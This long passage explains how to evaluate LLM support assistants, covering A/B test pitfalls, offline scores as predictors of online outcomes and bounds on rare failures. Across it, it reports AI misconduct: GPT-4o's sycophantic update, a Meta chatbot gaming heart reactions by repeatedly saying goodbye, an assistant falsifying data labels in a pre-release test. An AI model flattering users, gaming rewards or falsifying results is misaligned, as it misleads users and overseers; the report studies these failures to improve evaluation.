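An A/B test can measure an outcome perfectly and still favour the worse service. Every common outcome for a support assistant has this weakness:

| Outcome | How it can improve while the service gets worse |
|---|---|
| Fewer repeat contacts | Customers give up |
| Higher satisfaction | The assistant passes hard cases to staff |
| Fewer transfers to staff | The assistant makes it harder to reach a person |
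| More thumbs-up ratings | Replies flatter customers or promise refunds that the policy forbids |
| Higher retention (customers who stay) | The assistant makes accounts difficult to close |

The satisfaction score for conversations the assistant handles can rise even as overall satisfaction falls. Suppose that, of 1,000 conversations, customers are satisfied in 90% of the 800 easy ones and 50% of the 200 hard ones, for an average of 82%. A new version sends 150 of the hard cases to staff, where a long queue leaves only 40% of customers satisfied. The assistant now handles 850 conversations and satisfies 745 of those customers, or 88%, but satisfaction across all 1,000 has fallen to 80.5%. The retailer avoids this error by counting every customer it assigned to a version, including those sent to staff.

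The definition of success can have the same fault. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that handles support cases and passes uncertain steps to human operators. The paper counts a session as automated if the system was waiting for a customer's reply and none came in time. If the customer wrote later, a new session began. A customer who left in frustration therefore counted as a success for automation, although operators also graded whether resolutions were correct, without knowing which system had produced them.

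Measuring several outcomes makes a flaw in any one measure less likely to decide the result. In T-Tech's eight-day test, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Stoianov and colleagues note that a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem, so they also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. Customers giving up could explain the first two results, but not the lower error rate.

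Airbnb's new assistant offered to connect customers to a person in 2.5% of replies, down from 9.6%. The share of cases that reached staff fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.2%. This is reassuring about customers' access to a person, but it also means that staff had almost as many cases as before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

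*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several tests that OpenAI had run on the update. The offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use.

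The doubts came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' vague unease.

By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

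The company's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

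Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated. The mistake was to treat this as evidence that the update was good for them. Training the model on user ratings made this worse, because the A/B test also measured ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so a good result on that test was weaker evidence than it looked.

OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception could block a release even when A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It is still hard to say how much weight a tester's unease deserves, because OpenAI gives no figures on how often such unease had been unfounded. The retailer can at least ask the uneasy tester for examples and turn them into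 test cases before deciding.

### Expert grading in the Nairobi clinics

Experts can look for errors that customers don't notice, as doctors did in Penda Health's study of its GPT-4o assistant in Nairobi. The study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

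Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool. In total, 57 clinicians had it and 49 didn't. Penda randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns from a warning about one patient will apply the lesson to the next. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal as a clinician writes notes. For the 49 clinicians without access, the software recorded the signals but didn't display them. A panel of 108 doctors then graded a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

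Diagnostic errors fell by about 5.5 percentage points and treatment errors by about 7. Pairs of doctors who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Since the doctors didn't know which group each visit came from, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. The tool also led clinicians to write longer notes, which is a more serious concern because some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care.

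The hidden signals revealed a problem that no offline test of the model would have found. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red signal, so clinicians who could see the warnings were mostly not acting on them. Penda made the tool faster and coached its staff, and the figure fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool while staying at 40% for the others. In the first month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, which could be chance. The improvement therefore came from the whole deployed system, including the coaching. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

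Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), so a clinic that used patient retention to measure the quality of its doctors would have rewarded bad prescriptions.

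A later trial made patients' health the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure within 14 days, which includes unresolved symptoms and missed diagnoses, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

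The trial is consistent with the earlier study. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, while patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Failures were so rare that even a real improvement in decisions would change the outcome for few people. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians in the same building could also exchange advice, which would shrink the difference between the groups. One clinician in the first study said that better note-taking had spread to colleagues without the tool.

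### Grading a weekly sample

The retailer's customers, its help pages and the vendor's model keep changing after an A/B test ends, so monitoring means continuing to measure. Each week the software draws 200 random traces, and the support lead grades them against the same rubric.

Suppose the usual pass rate is 90%, and the team investigates whenever fewer than 170 of the 200 pass. If nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If the true rate drops to 80%, the team will notice in the first week about 95% of the time. If it slips to 87%, the chance of an alarm is about 17% each week, so a small decline can go unnoticed for weeks. Pooling four weeks of grades makes such a decline easier to see.

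When the alarm goes off, the team first compares pass rates for each kind of question. If those rates are unchanged but the mix of questions is different, the alarm came from a change in customers' needs rather than in the assistant. The nightly run of stored questions can reveal changes in the assistant, such as a model update by the vendor.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company that inspects its support assistant's conversations around the clock, mainly with a second language model. The company judges each conversation by the policy in force at the time, so a refund that was correct in March doesn't count as an error after a new rule in April. Once a review has confirmed a failure, the company works out whether the assistant's model, its written instructions or a tool caused it, and retrains the model only for the model's own errors.

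Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it quickly. Borovkov and colleagues divide conversations by type of issue and track each type separately. When a type crosses a warning level, the company switches off automation for that type alone, and operators go back to approving the system's suggestions until the system has been retrained on their corrections. The retailer could likewise switch off automation for refund disputes and let the assistant keep handling delivery questions.

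### Feedback from people who choose to give it

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but they come from a self-selected minority. Suppose 90% of 10,000 customers are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the others leave a rating, the retailer gets 180 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%. If more prominent rating buttons then raise the response rate among satisfied customers to 5%, while the others still respond at 10%, approval rises to 82% without any change in the service.

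Penda's clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. But clinicians can rate advice positively without following it. In the first two weeks, about 87% of ratings were positive, while clinicians with the tool left red signals unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them.

Negative feedback is also ambiguous. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 suggestions that operators had rejected and found that 37.2% of the rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps. A team that treated every rejection as an error would have overstated the error rate and trained the system on the operators' habits.

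Satisfaction surveys have the same problem with missing answers. Of the 57 Penda clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey, and all of them said it had improved the care they gave. The 21 who didn't answer may have liked it less. To check whether customers who ignored its survey were less satisfied, the retailer could phone a random sample of them and ask the same question.

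## Whether an offline improvement predicts an online one

The retailer needs about four weeks to run an A/B test that can detect a two-point gain in the share of problems resolved, while the engineer can write a new prompt in an afternoon. She would like to release some prompts as soon as they do well on her stored cases. This is risky because many promising changes turn out not to help. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in the release of an improvement. To skip the A/B test, she needs evidence that prompts that raise the offline pass rate usually also raise the share of problems resolved.

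### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Teams often say that they have validated an offline test, but they can mean very different things:

| Finding | Items compared | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A judge agrees with people on outputs | Single replies | The judge and the support lead give most replies the same verdict |
| A benchmark ranks models as people do | Whole models | Models with higher scores also win more votes from users |
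| A score predicts outcomes for individual users | Customers in one experiment | Customers who get high-scoring replies write again less often |
| Changes in a score predict changes in outcomes | Changes to the assistant | Prompts that raised the pass rate more also raised resolution more |

Schultzberg separates these findings and argues that only the one about changes can justify a release without an A/B test. The engineer is deciding about a change, so she needs evidence from earlier changes showing how much the offline score and the online outcome moved each time.

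Schultzberg proves that a score can predict outcomes for individual customers without a higher score predicting a better online result, or the reverse. Suppose the judge scores replies for detail, and new prompts affect customers only by making replies more detailed. More detail helps customers with delivery questions but confuses those in refund disputes. In any single A/B test, the scores then explain the whole effect on customers. But if half of the prompts concern deliveries and half concern refunds, a higher score doesn't indicate whether resolution will rise or fall.

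A benchmark whose scores match votes well may still be useless for choosing between two versions of a system prompt, even if it separates weak models from strong ones. The same is true of text-overlap metrics.

### Nubank's support assistants

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, is one of the few companies that have published offline and online results for the same series of changes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven versions of an assistant that answers customers who are waiting for a bank card. The first version, V0, could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions, up to V10, added a step-by-step procedure, delivery tracking and the ability to send a replacement card.

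Nubank built five yes-or-no judges for this assistant, each for one kind of failure, such as not checking the delivery data. Three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 cases for each judge, and the majority label counted as correct. Software then rewrote the judges' prompts to fit the labels. On held-out cases, accuracy was 73 to 89% for the four judges with published results. The most accurate judge got 24 of about 27 test cases right, but always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. The published margin of error for that judge is zero, but it reflects only variation between repeated runs on the same cases. The 95% Wilson interval for 24 out of 27 is 72% to 96%.

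Gupta and colleagues also report kappas, which measure how well different judge models agree with each other. With one judge's rewritten prompt, GPT-5 and o3 had a kappa of 0.95, and the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.75. These figures show that the instructions had become clear enough for the models to apply them in the same way, but only the accuracy figures are evidence about agreement with people.

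The bank measured satisfaction online by asking customers, straight after each conversation, how likely they were to recommend the service. V8 and V10 had the largest offline gains, with average failure rates about 20 to 25 points below V0's, and also the largest satisfaction gains, up to 37 points. V6 barely improved either offline or online. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by up to 29 points, so the assistant did not gain satisfaction by passing hard cases to staff.

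Nubank's results do not fully support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that offline gains reliably predict online ones. Nubank used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked those versions too. The versions also built on one another, so if V8 gained both offline and online because it could replace a card, V10 probably gained for the same reason, and the two are not independent confirmations. Being able to replace a card is also a far bigger improvement on V0 than a reworded prompt would be, so the results may not apply to small changes.

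The size of the online gain for a given offline gain also varied enormously between Nubank's products:

| Assistant | Fall in failure rate offline | Gain in satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points on average | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 points on two of its checks | 4.5 points |

Each product had its own checks, so the offline figures are not on a common scale, which is a good reason not to apply the relationship found in one product to another. In card delivery, a 20-point offline improvement came with a 37-point rise in satisfaction. Predictions based on that relationship would have badly underestimated the satisfaction gain for the debt assistant and overestimated it for the credit-limit assistant.

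### Twenty experiments on GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests edits to code while a developer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) compares offline scores with the results of 20 completed A/B tests, in two phases of about ten. The teams had five offline tests. Augmented HumanEval, adapted from a public benchmark, removes part of a program and runs unit tests on the model's replacement. The other four were specific to the product. Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and compare the model's suggestions with ones that people have labelled. In Pseudo-Online Evaluation, a language-model judge estimates whether a developer would accept a suggestion, given what the developer did with an earlier one. Qualitative Must-Haves consists of 19 cases based on known failures, and Output View Kind records what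 kinds of edits a model makes.

These are rank correlations for some of the pairs. "Code kept" means characters of suggested code that the developer accepted and had not undone after five minutes.

| Offline result | Online outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line accuracy | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
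| Simulation Tests, total score | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, acceptances per rejection | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, acceptances per rejection | Code kept | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves, cases passed | Code kept | Only one result | 0.06 |

Higher scores on the Simulation Tests correlated with more dismissed suggestions in both phases, and also with more suggestions shown. This is probably because the score partly measures how often a model makes a suggestion at all. A team that released the highest-scoring model could easily interrupt developers more.

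Pseudo-Online Evaluation did better at predicting dismissals, which it was built to do. Models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections had fewer dismissals in both phases, but the ratio did not predict how much code developers kept.

Microsoft's teams call all these associations descriptive and warn against treating them as evidence that the scores will predict future experiments. None was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of pairs tested. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even without that adjustment, so useful relationships could have been missed. The candidates had also passed offline screening before their A/B tests, which narrows the range of scores and usually weakens a correlation.

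Some of the online differences came from parts of the system other than the model, so no offline score for the model could have predicted them. For example, the teams stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after a developer had ignored it, and dismissals per user fell by 22% with the model unchanged.

### A score that predicted hearts

The highest correlation comes from Meta's chatbot, where users can react to a reply with a heart and do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on a million past messages to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The researchers then ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average estimate with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The Pearson correlation was 0.95.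 By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was clearly strong even with only ten versions.

Hearts are unusually easy to predict because a user gives one to a particular reply, within moments of reading it, and usually for its tone. Han and colleagues found similarly high correlations for several other reactions, but warn that much harder outcomes to predict include those that don't depend on particular replies and long-term ones such as whether users keep using the chatbot. The retailer's main outcome, no second contact within seven days, is somewhere between these and hearts in difficulty.

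None of the ten versions had been trained to get hearts. The researchers next trained three versions with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts compared with weight 0 | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

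Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn while the user was still trying to talk. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The offline score still predicted hearts, since both rose together, but hearts no longer tracked the quality of the conversation. Choosing a version by an A/B test that counted only hearts would have meant picking the worst of the three, much as ChatGPT's user ratings favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

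### Predictions fixed before the experiments

A score's correlation with past experiments can look better than it is if researchers adjusted the score to fit those experiments. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by settling on their method before a new series of experiments on an assistant at Meta. Their full record covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, and the main test uses 113 comparisons from the latest eight.

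They first trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. Each candidate version then answered the same 4,832 stored prompts, and the classifier scored its replies. A formula fitted to earlier experiments converted the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement over seven days. The formula had four inputs, including whether the two versions ran on models of the same capability tier.

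If the method predicted a clear rise or fall, Li and colleagues counted the prediction as right only when the A/B test found a statistically significant effect in the same direction:

| Comparison | Classifier score alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different tiers (35 comparisons) | 1 of 32 predictions right, 31 in the wrong direction | 33 of 33 right |
| Models from the same tier (78 comparisons) | 23 of 40 right, none in the wrong direction | 25 of 42 right, none in the wrong direction |

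In comparisons between tiers, the classifier's scores almost always predicted the wrong direction. The formula corrected this mainly by accounting for tier. In an earlier batch of experiments, tier alone correctly predicted the direction of nearly every such effect. The perfect result in the top row is therefore weak evidence that anyone can predict engagement from an assistant's replies.

The engineer's prompts all run on the same model, so the bottom row is closer to her situation. About 60% of the formula's clear predictions matched a significant effect. In the other 17 cases, the A/B test found no significant effect, perhaps because the true effect was small. The full formula was only slightly better than the classifier alone, and the difference could be due to chance. A match rate of about 60% would be useful for deciding which prompts to test first, but it isn't high enough to justify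 releasing them untested, and Li and colleagues don't propose that.

On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the new method had an F1 score of 72%. Five other evaluation methods in use at Meta, a mix of language-model judges and rule-based checks, scored between 0% and 47%. Engineers had evidently been using some methods that gave them little information about engagement. Engagement is also a doubtful goal, for the same reason that hearts are.

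Choosing test cases selectively could help a team with a small test set. Li and colleagues had a language model pick the points in stored conversations where a weak and a strong assistant would probably respond differently. With 100 such cases, the F1 score was 66%, compared with 32% for 100 random ones. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

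### How noise hides a relationship

The weak correlations for Copilot could mean that the offline tests measured the wrong thing or that both sets of results were noisy. Schultzberg shows how to tell these explanations apart.

Every change has a true offline effect, which an endless supply of test cases would reveal, and a true online effect, which an endless A/B test would reveal. A company's records contain only estimates. Let $V_S$ and $V_Y$ be the variances of the true offline and online effects across changes, $C$ their covariance, and $N_S$ and $N_Y$ the average variances of the errors in the estimates. If the offline and online errors are unrelated, they leave the covariance alone but add to both variances. The squared correlation between the estimates is then approximately

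$$r_{\text{observed}}^2 = \frac{C^2}{(V_S+N_S)(V_Y+N_Y)} = \frac{V_S}{V_S+N_S}\times\frac{V_Y}{V_Y+N_Y}\times r_{\text{true}}^2$$

Schultzberg's example is a support assistant much like the retailer's. The true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the offline test has a standard error of 1 point, so the first fraction is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. The true online effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 points, so the second fraction is $0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.5$. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the observed one is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Someone who took 0.24 at face value would conclude that the offline test explains about a quarter of the variation in online effects, when it explains more than half.

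To make the correction, the team reverses the same calculation. It knows the standard error of each result, so it can subtract the average error variance from each observed variance. In the example, this reduces the variances from 5 and 0.18 to 4 and 0.09. The squared covariance is 0.216, and $0.216/(4 \times 0.09)$ recovers the 0.6.

The retailer's results would be much noisier than this. The engineer's comparison of two prompts on 200 cases had a standard error of about 2.5 points, and an A/B test with 8,800 customers per version has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the retailer's changes vary as much as those in the example, the two fractions are 0.39 and 0.15, and a true squared correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.035. The engineer's offline test could predict online results well, and her records would barely show it. Reducing the online standard error to 0.3 points would take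 roughly 50,000 customers per version, or 100 days per test.

Correcting an estimate for noise can't recover the information lost to that noise. Schultzberg ran simulations with 200 past changes, a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. Correction raised the average estimate from 0.13 to 0.53, but the corrected estimate still typically missed the true value by 0.17.

### Release, reject or run an A/B test

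The engineer needs more than a correlation to decide what to do with a prompt that gained three points offline. Schultzberg turns the corrected figures into a rule for each new change. If the engineer accepts a 10% risk, she releases a prompt when the chance that it fails to help customers is at most 10%, and rejects it when the chance that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise, she runs an A/B test.

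To calculate the risk, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average offline and online effects of past changes, and let $N$ be the error variance of the new offline result. For an observed offline gain of $x$, the predicted online effect is

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{C}{V_S+N}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

and the variance of the true effect around that prediction is

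$$v = V_Y - \frac{C^2}{V_S+N}$$

The averages in the example are 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points online. That makes the predicted online effect $0.05 + 0.093(x-0.5)$, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A gain of 10 points offline would on average bring less than one point online. Four possible results work out as follows:

| Observed offline change | Predicted online effect | Chance of no benefit | Decision |
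|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Release |
| +2.94 points | +0.28 points | 10% | Release (the threshold) |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | A/B test |
| −3.5 points | −0.32 points | 93% | Reject |

The threshold for rejection is −3.02 points. With these thresholds, the company releases about 14% of changes and rejects about 6% on offline evidence alone, so it still needs an experiment for four changes in five. About 5% of the released changes would not help, which is less than 10% because most of them score well above the release threshold.

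The rule saves more experiments if the offline test is a better predictor, but fewer than one might expect:

| True squared correlation | Release above | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even if an offline test explains 90% of the variation in online effects, more than half of the changes still need A/B tests. Most changes have small effects, so even a small prediction error can reverse the sign of the predicted effect.

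The engineer's prompt raised the pass rate from 84% to 89%. The threshold of 2.94 points assumes an offline standard error of 1 point, but hers is 2.5, which raises the threshold to 6.8 points. Her gain of 5 points is below that and carries a 17% risk of no benefit, so she has to run the A/B test. A test set of about 1,300 cases would have reduced the standard error to 1 point and allowed a release, as long as the gain held up and the judge was equally accurate for both prompts.

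The rule also covers only one online outcome. A prompt could lead to more resolved problems but also more wrong refunds, which the retailer tracks as a guardrail in its A/B tests. The retailer would need separate offline checks for such harm before it could release anything by this rule.

### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. He removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers and kept one headline change per test, which left 183 changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

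Both measurements were fairly precise. The two fractions in the noise formula were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could have lowered the squared correlation by only about a third. The corrected value was still 0.023. The threshold for release was 134 points, which no change could reach on a scale of 0 to 100, so under the rule all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

The offline score probably failed to predict clicks because it measured clarity, and a headline that holds back the main point may be less clear but get more clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately to show that a precise offline score can be useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't designed for. A judge that scored how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks better.

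The example shows that the rule can detect a bad predictor and block every release. Because nothing was released, it provides no evidence that releases under the rule would turn out well. Schultzberg supports that claim with proofs and simulations, which depend on their assumptions.

### Past changes have to resemble the next one

The strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A company's records usually mix reworded prompts, new retrieval methods and replacements of the whole model, and mixing them can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one type of change. Suppose offline and online effects are uncorrelated among prompt changes, and also among model replacements. If model replacements have much larger average effects on both measures, the combined records form two clusters on a plot, one at the bottom left and one at the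 top right. Schultzberg constructs such a case in which the squared correlation is 0 within each group and 0.81 overall.

This could explain part of Nubank's result, since some of its versions gained new abilities. It is also why Meta's near-perfect predictions between model tiers don't help the engineer with a new prompt.

Combining records from different types of change can lead to the release of changes that don't help. In another simulation, one type of change had a squared correlation of 0.72 and the other 0.02. A rule fitted to both together, with a 5% risk limit, released about 10% of the second type, and 10.6% of those releases didn't help. A rule fitted to the second type alone would have sent every change of that type to an A/B test. Schultzberg recommends defining the types before looking at the results and never combining them, though this divides an already small set of records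 into smaller ones.

### Departures from the normal distribution

The rule can keep the share of releases that fail to help below the risk limit even when effects are not normally distributed. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 10% limit, 6% of releases failed to help when effects included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and 4% failed to help when offline effects were lopsided.

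A hidden subgroup is much more dangerous. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a group whose offline gains were poor predictors of online gains, and the records did not identify these changes. As a result, 26% of releases failed to help, more than twice the promised limit. A team that checked only its correlation would not notice the problem, because the estimated squared correlation was 0.34, very close to the true 0.33.

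The formula also assumes that each extra point offline produces the same gain online, which is doubtful when scores are near the maximum. Raising correct replies from 60% to 70% may help customers more than raising them from 95% to 99%. It may also help them less, if customers only begin to trust an assistant that is nearly always right.

Finally, the offline and online errors must be unrelated. They usually are if the engineer runs the prompts on stored cases and measures resolution on other customers. If a judge scores the same live conversations that count towards resolution, a chance run of difficult customers lowers both results, which makes the score look like a better predictor than it is. In the simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true squared correlation of 0.6 appear as 0.98.

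### A log of 200 launches

Schultzberg's example uses 200 past changes, each with an offline result and an A/B test. If the retailer ran its tests one at a time, with three weeks of enrolment each, it would need more than eleven years to run 200. By then it would have replaced the model many times, and the oldest results would hardly be comparable with those of the next change.

Large companies that run many tests at once can build such a log, but 200 changes still leave considerable uncertainty. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, the rule exceeded the limit for 20% of logs with 100 changes, 13% of logs with 200 and 6% of logs with 400. The average risk was about 3%, but in the worst case 17% of releases failed to help. A company has only one log and can't tell whether it is one for which the rule exceeds the limit.

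Most logs also leave out changes that did badly offline, because teams seldom run A/B tests on them. This should make the offline test look weaker than it is, as it may have done for Copilot, but Schultzberg's correction can make it look too strong. In his example, the observed offline variance is 1.5, of which 0.5 is noise. If the company tests only changes with above-average offline results, the variance in its log falls to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves 0.05, and dividing by this gives an impossible squared correlation of about 2.4. The software then replaces it with the nearest possible value, 1, which implies a perfect relationship. The true value is 0.6, so the company will release too many changes. A different calculation can correct for the selection, but only if the company knows what rule it used to pick changes for testing.

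### Random audits after release

A company that follows the rule no longer learns how the changes it releases without a test perform. This matters because people and software start to optimize for the score. If engineers keep rewriting prompts until the judge gives a high score, they may find wording that raises the score without helping customers, like the goodbyes that collected hearts.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period and releases about 19 of them on offline evidence. From the seventh period on, very large offline gains no longer brought matching online gains. The share of releases that failed to help rose to 31%, or about six per period, which was three times the promised limit. Monitoring the company's remaining A/B tests detected the problem in just 1.7% of simulated runs, because those tests covered only changes with moderate scores.

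The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of releases anyway. The new version can go live for most users while a small group keeps the old one, so the audit doesn't delay the release. When the company audited 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began.

Audits reduce the number of experiments the rule avoids. If the rule releases 14% of changes and rejects 6% without an experiment, it avoids experiments for 20% of changes. If the company then audits 40% of the releases, that share falls to about 14%.

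### Choosing which prompts to test

The retailer can't realistically release prompts on offline evidence alone, but it can use offline results to choose which prompts to test in its dozen or so A/B tests a year. Spotify also recommends using offline evaluation as a filter before the experiment. If the engineer has six new prompts, she can A/B test the one with the best results on the stored cases. Choosing a prompt to test requires much less evidence than releasing one, because the A/B test will still reveal a bad prompt before it reaches most customers.

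She should occasionally pick a prompt with a mediocre offline score at random and test it online. Otherwise she won't find out whether her stored cases lead her to reject prompts that customers would have liked. For every test, she can record the type of change, the offline and online effects, and their standard errors. After two years she will have perhaps 25 results, which is too few for Schultzberg's rule. But if the prompts with the largest offline gains have repeatedly failed to help customers, she will know that her test set needs improvement.

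## Rare failures and models that recognise a test

Pass rates and A/B tests work best for outcomes that occur often. But some failures matter to the retailer even if they occur only once in 10,000 conversations, such as telling a customer to keep charging an overheating battery. A test of ordinary size will probably contain no such failure, whether or not the assistant is safe.

### What a clean result rules out

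Suppose the assistant handles $n$ test conversations without a single harmful reply. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For 1,000 conversations,

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.30\%$$

A good shortcut is $3/n$. The last two columns show how many failures a day each clean result leaves possible:

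| Clean test cases | Upper bound | At 1,000 conversations a day | At 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every three years | 1 |

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task before the model's release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the falsification entirely.

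The bound is also valid only if the test cases are independent and drawn in the same way as real conversations. If the 1,000 cases are 100 questions, each phrased ten ways, the bound could be as high as 3%. If a judge misses one harmful reply in five, the original bound rises from 0.30% to 0.37%. And if the test contains no messages in Portuguese, the result sets no limit on the failure rate in Portuguese.

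### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A language model's replies vary, so a query that got a harmless reply in the test might get a harmful one on the 500th attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to estimate risks that a normal test would miss. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They can sample many replies and count the harmful ones or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence.

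Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions

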